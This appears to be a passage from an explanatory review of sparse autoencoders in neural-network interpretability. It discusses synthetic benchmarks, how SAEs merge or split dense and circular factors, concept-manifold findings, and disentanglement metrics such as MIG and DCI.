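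In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the synthetic features more like those they expect in real networks. They placed 16,384 features in 768 units, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, just as an image can show a golden retriever only if it shows a dog. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million examples.

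Each latent was matched to the feature with the closest direction and scored by the F1 between them. Matryoshka SAEs did best, averaging about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to detect these features more accurately than the SAEs did. The comparison favours the classifiers, since SAEs get no labels, but it shows how much of the shortfall comes from the SAEs rather than the activations.

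Reconstruction quality did not reliably indicate whether an SAE had recovered the factors. One type of SAE picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It reconstructed the activations best, but did poorly on F1 and on how closely its directions matched the true ones. When the researchers represented the features with fewer units, its reconstructions improved but its match with the features got worse. It had apparently learned to exploit the overlaps between features.

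The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which makes them more likely to merge features that often occur together into one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE has latents. They found that stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. A full grid of factors has no such correlations, so this problem should matter more for photographs.

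### Why dense factors do not suit an SAE

SAEs are built for features like the synthetic ones above, which are sparse and each have a single direction. The factors in dSprites are dense, and some may follow curves.

The toy factors of colour and shape show why density matters. Suppose a layer has two units, where the first is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for square and −1 for circle. The four combinations of colour and shape are equally common. Since SAE latents cannot be negative, a dictionary that represents the factors separately needs four latents, one each for red, blue, square and circle. Every image activates two latents, each with a value of 1, so the total activity is 2.

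Another dictionary has one latent for each kind of image, such as "red square", with directions at 45 degrees to the units. Each image activates only one latent, with a value of 1.41. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty on latent activity decides between them, and it is lower for the one that merges colour and shape.

In this case, the SAE would make the alignment worse. The layer's own units score 1 on MIG, DCI disentanglement and DCI completeness. Each latent in the merged dictionary has 0.31 bit of information about colour and 0.31 bit about shape, so all three scores are 0. A TopK SAE with K = 1 would also have to merge the factors, while one with K = 2 could use either dictionary.

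The number of factor combinations limits how far an SAE can merge features. An SAE could not have a separate latent for every image in dSprites, but it could have latents for groups of similar images, such as large hearts near the left edge. This is a calculation about the training objective, and a trained SAE may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. But Klotz and colleagues list the merging of features that occur together among the known failures of SAEs.

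### One factor split over many latents

An SAE can also split a continuous factor across several latents, even if nothing else varies. The number of latents depends on the path the activations follow as the factor changes. If they move along a straight line through their average, two latents are enough, one for each side of the average, and the sparsity penalty does not favor adding more.

When the angle of a heart traces a circular path, an SAE can represent it with four latents, for the positive and negative parts of its cosine and sine. If the circle has a radius of 1, the total activity of these latents averages 1.27. With latents for more directions around the circle, each angle lies closer to one of those directions, and the total can fall towards 1. A penalty on total activity therefore favours many latents that each cover a narrow range of angles.

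This may affect more than the circular factors. Uselis and colleagues found that even an ordered factor such as position can span several dimensions in pretrained vision networks, so its path may also be curved.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent such a curve or surface. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole shape, with at most one latent for each dimension the shape needs. In *shattering*, different latents cover separate parts of the shape. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group is enough to represent it.

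One experiment tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 48 artificial shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Each activation vector was a sum of points from a few of these shapes, and the researchers varied K, the number of latents a TopK SAE could use at once. The SAE captured the shapes best when K was about 4. With a smaller K, it broke the shapes into pieces and used the same latents for unrelated shapes. With a larger K, it spread each shape over many redundant latents. An SAE with the wrong K can therefore fragment a factor even if its reconstructions are good.

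The researchers then examined five kinds of SAE trained on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as temperature, days of the week and years. The SAEs mostly diluted these concepts, needing far more latents than the concepts' shapes had dimensions. When representing years, most SAEs had some latents that depended on the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that depended on the decade. The study did not test vision networks. The same pressures apply wherever activations follow a curve, but it is unknown how strongly they affect position or angle in a vision network.

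Bhalla and colleagues argue that splitting is another reason SAEs trained from different seeds learn different latents. A curve can be divided into segments in many equally good ways, so two SAEs could split the same factor differently.

Individual latents can still be easy to label when a factor is split among them. Suppose eight latents each cover an eighth of the horizontal positions in dSprites, like the eight units described earlier. Each has a clear label, such as "far left", and DCI disentanglement is 1, but MIG is 0. One-to-one matching also scores poorly. For the label "left half", the best single latent has an F1 of 0.40, while three latents together reach 0.86 and four reach 1.

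Finding such groups without labels is harder. Bhalla and colleagues found that latents for the same concept do not necessarily have similar directions, so grouping them by direction fails. They got better results by looking at which latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another, but they still consider this method unreliable for latents with mixed responses. With a generated dataset, one can instead change one factor at a time and record which latents respond.

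Fel and colleagues and Klotz and colleagues tested vision SAEs against known labels, but neither group used dSprites, 3D Shapes, MPI3D or CLEVR, or reported MIG or DCI. A test with these datasets and metrics would need to compare the SAE's latents with the layer's own units and with an untrained SAE of the same size. High disentanglement with low completeness would suggest that the SAE had split the factors across several clean latents. If both scores were low but a probe on the latents still recovered the factors, the SAE would probably have merged them. CLEVR would test an SAE more fairly than the single-object grids, because it can supply sparser features.
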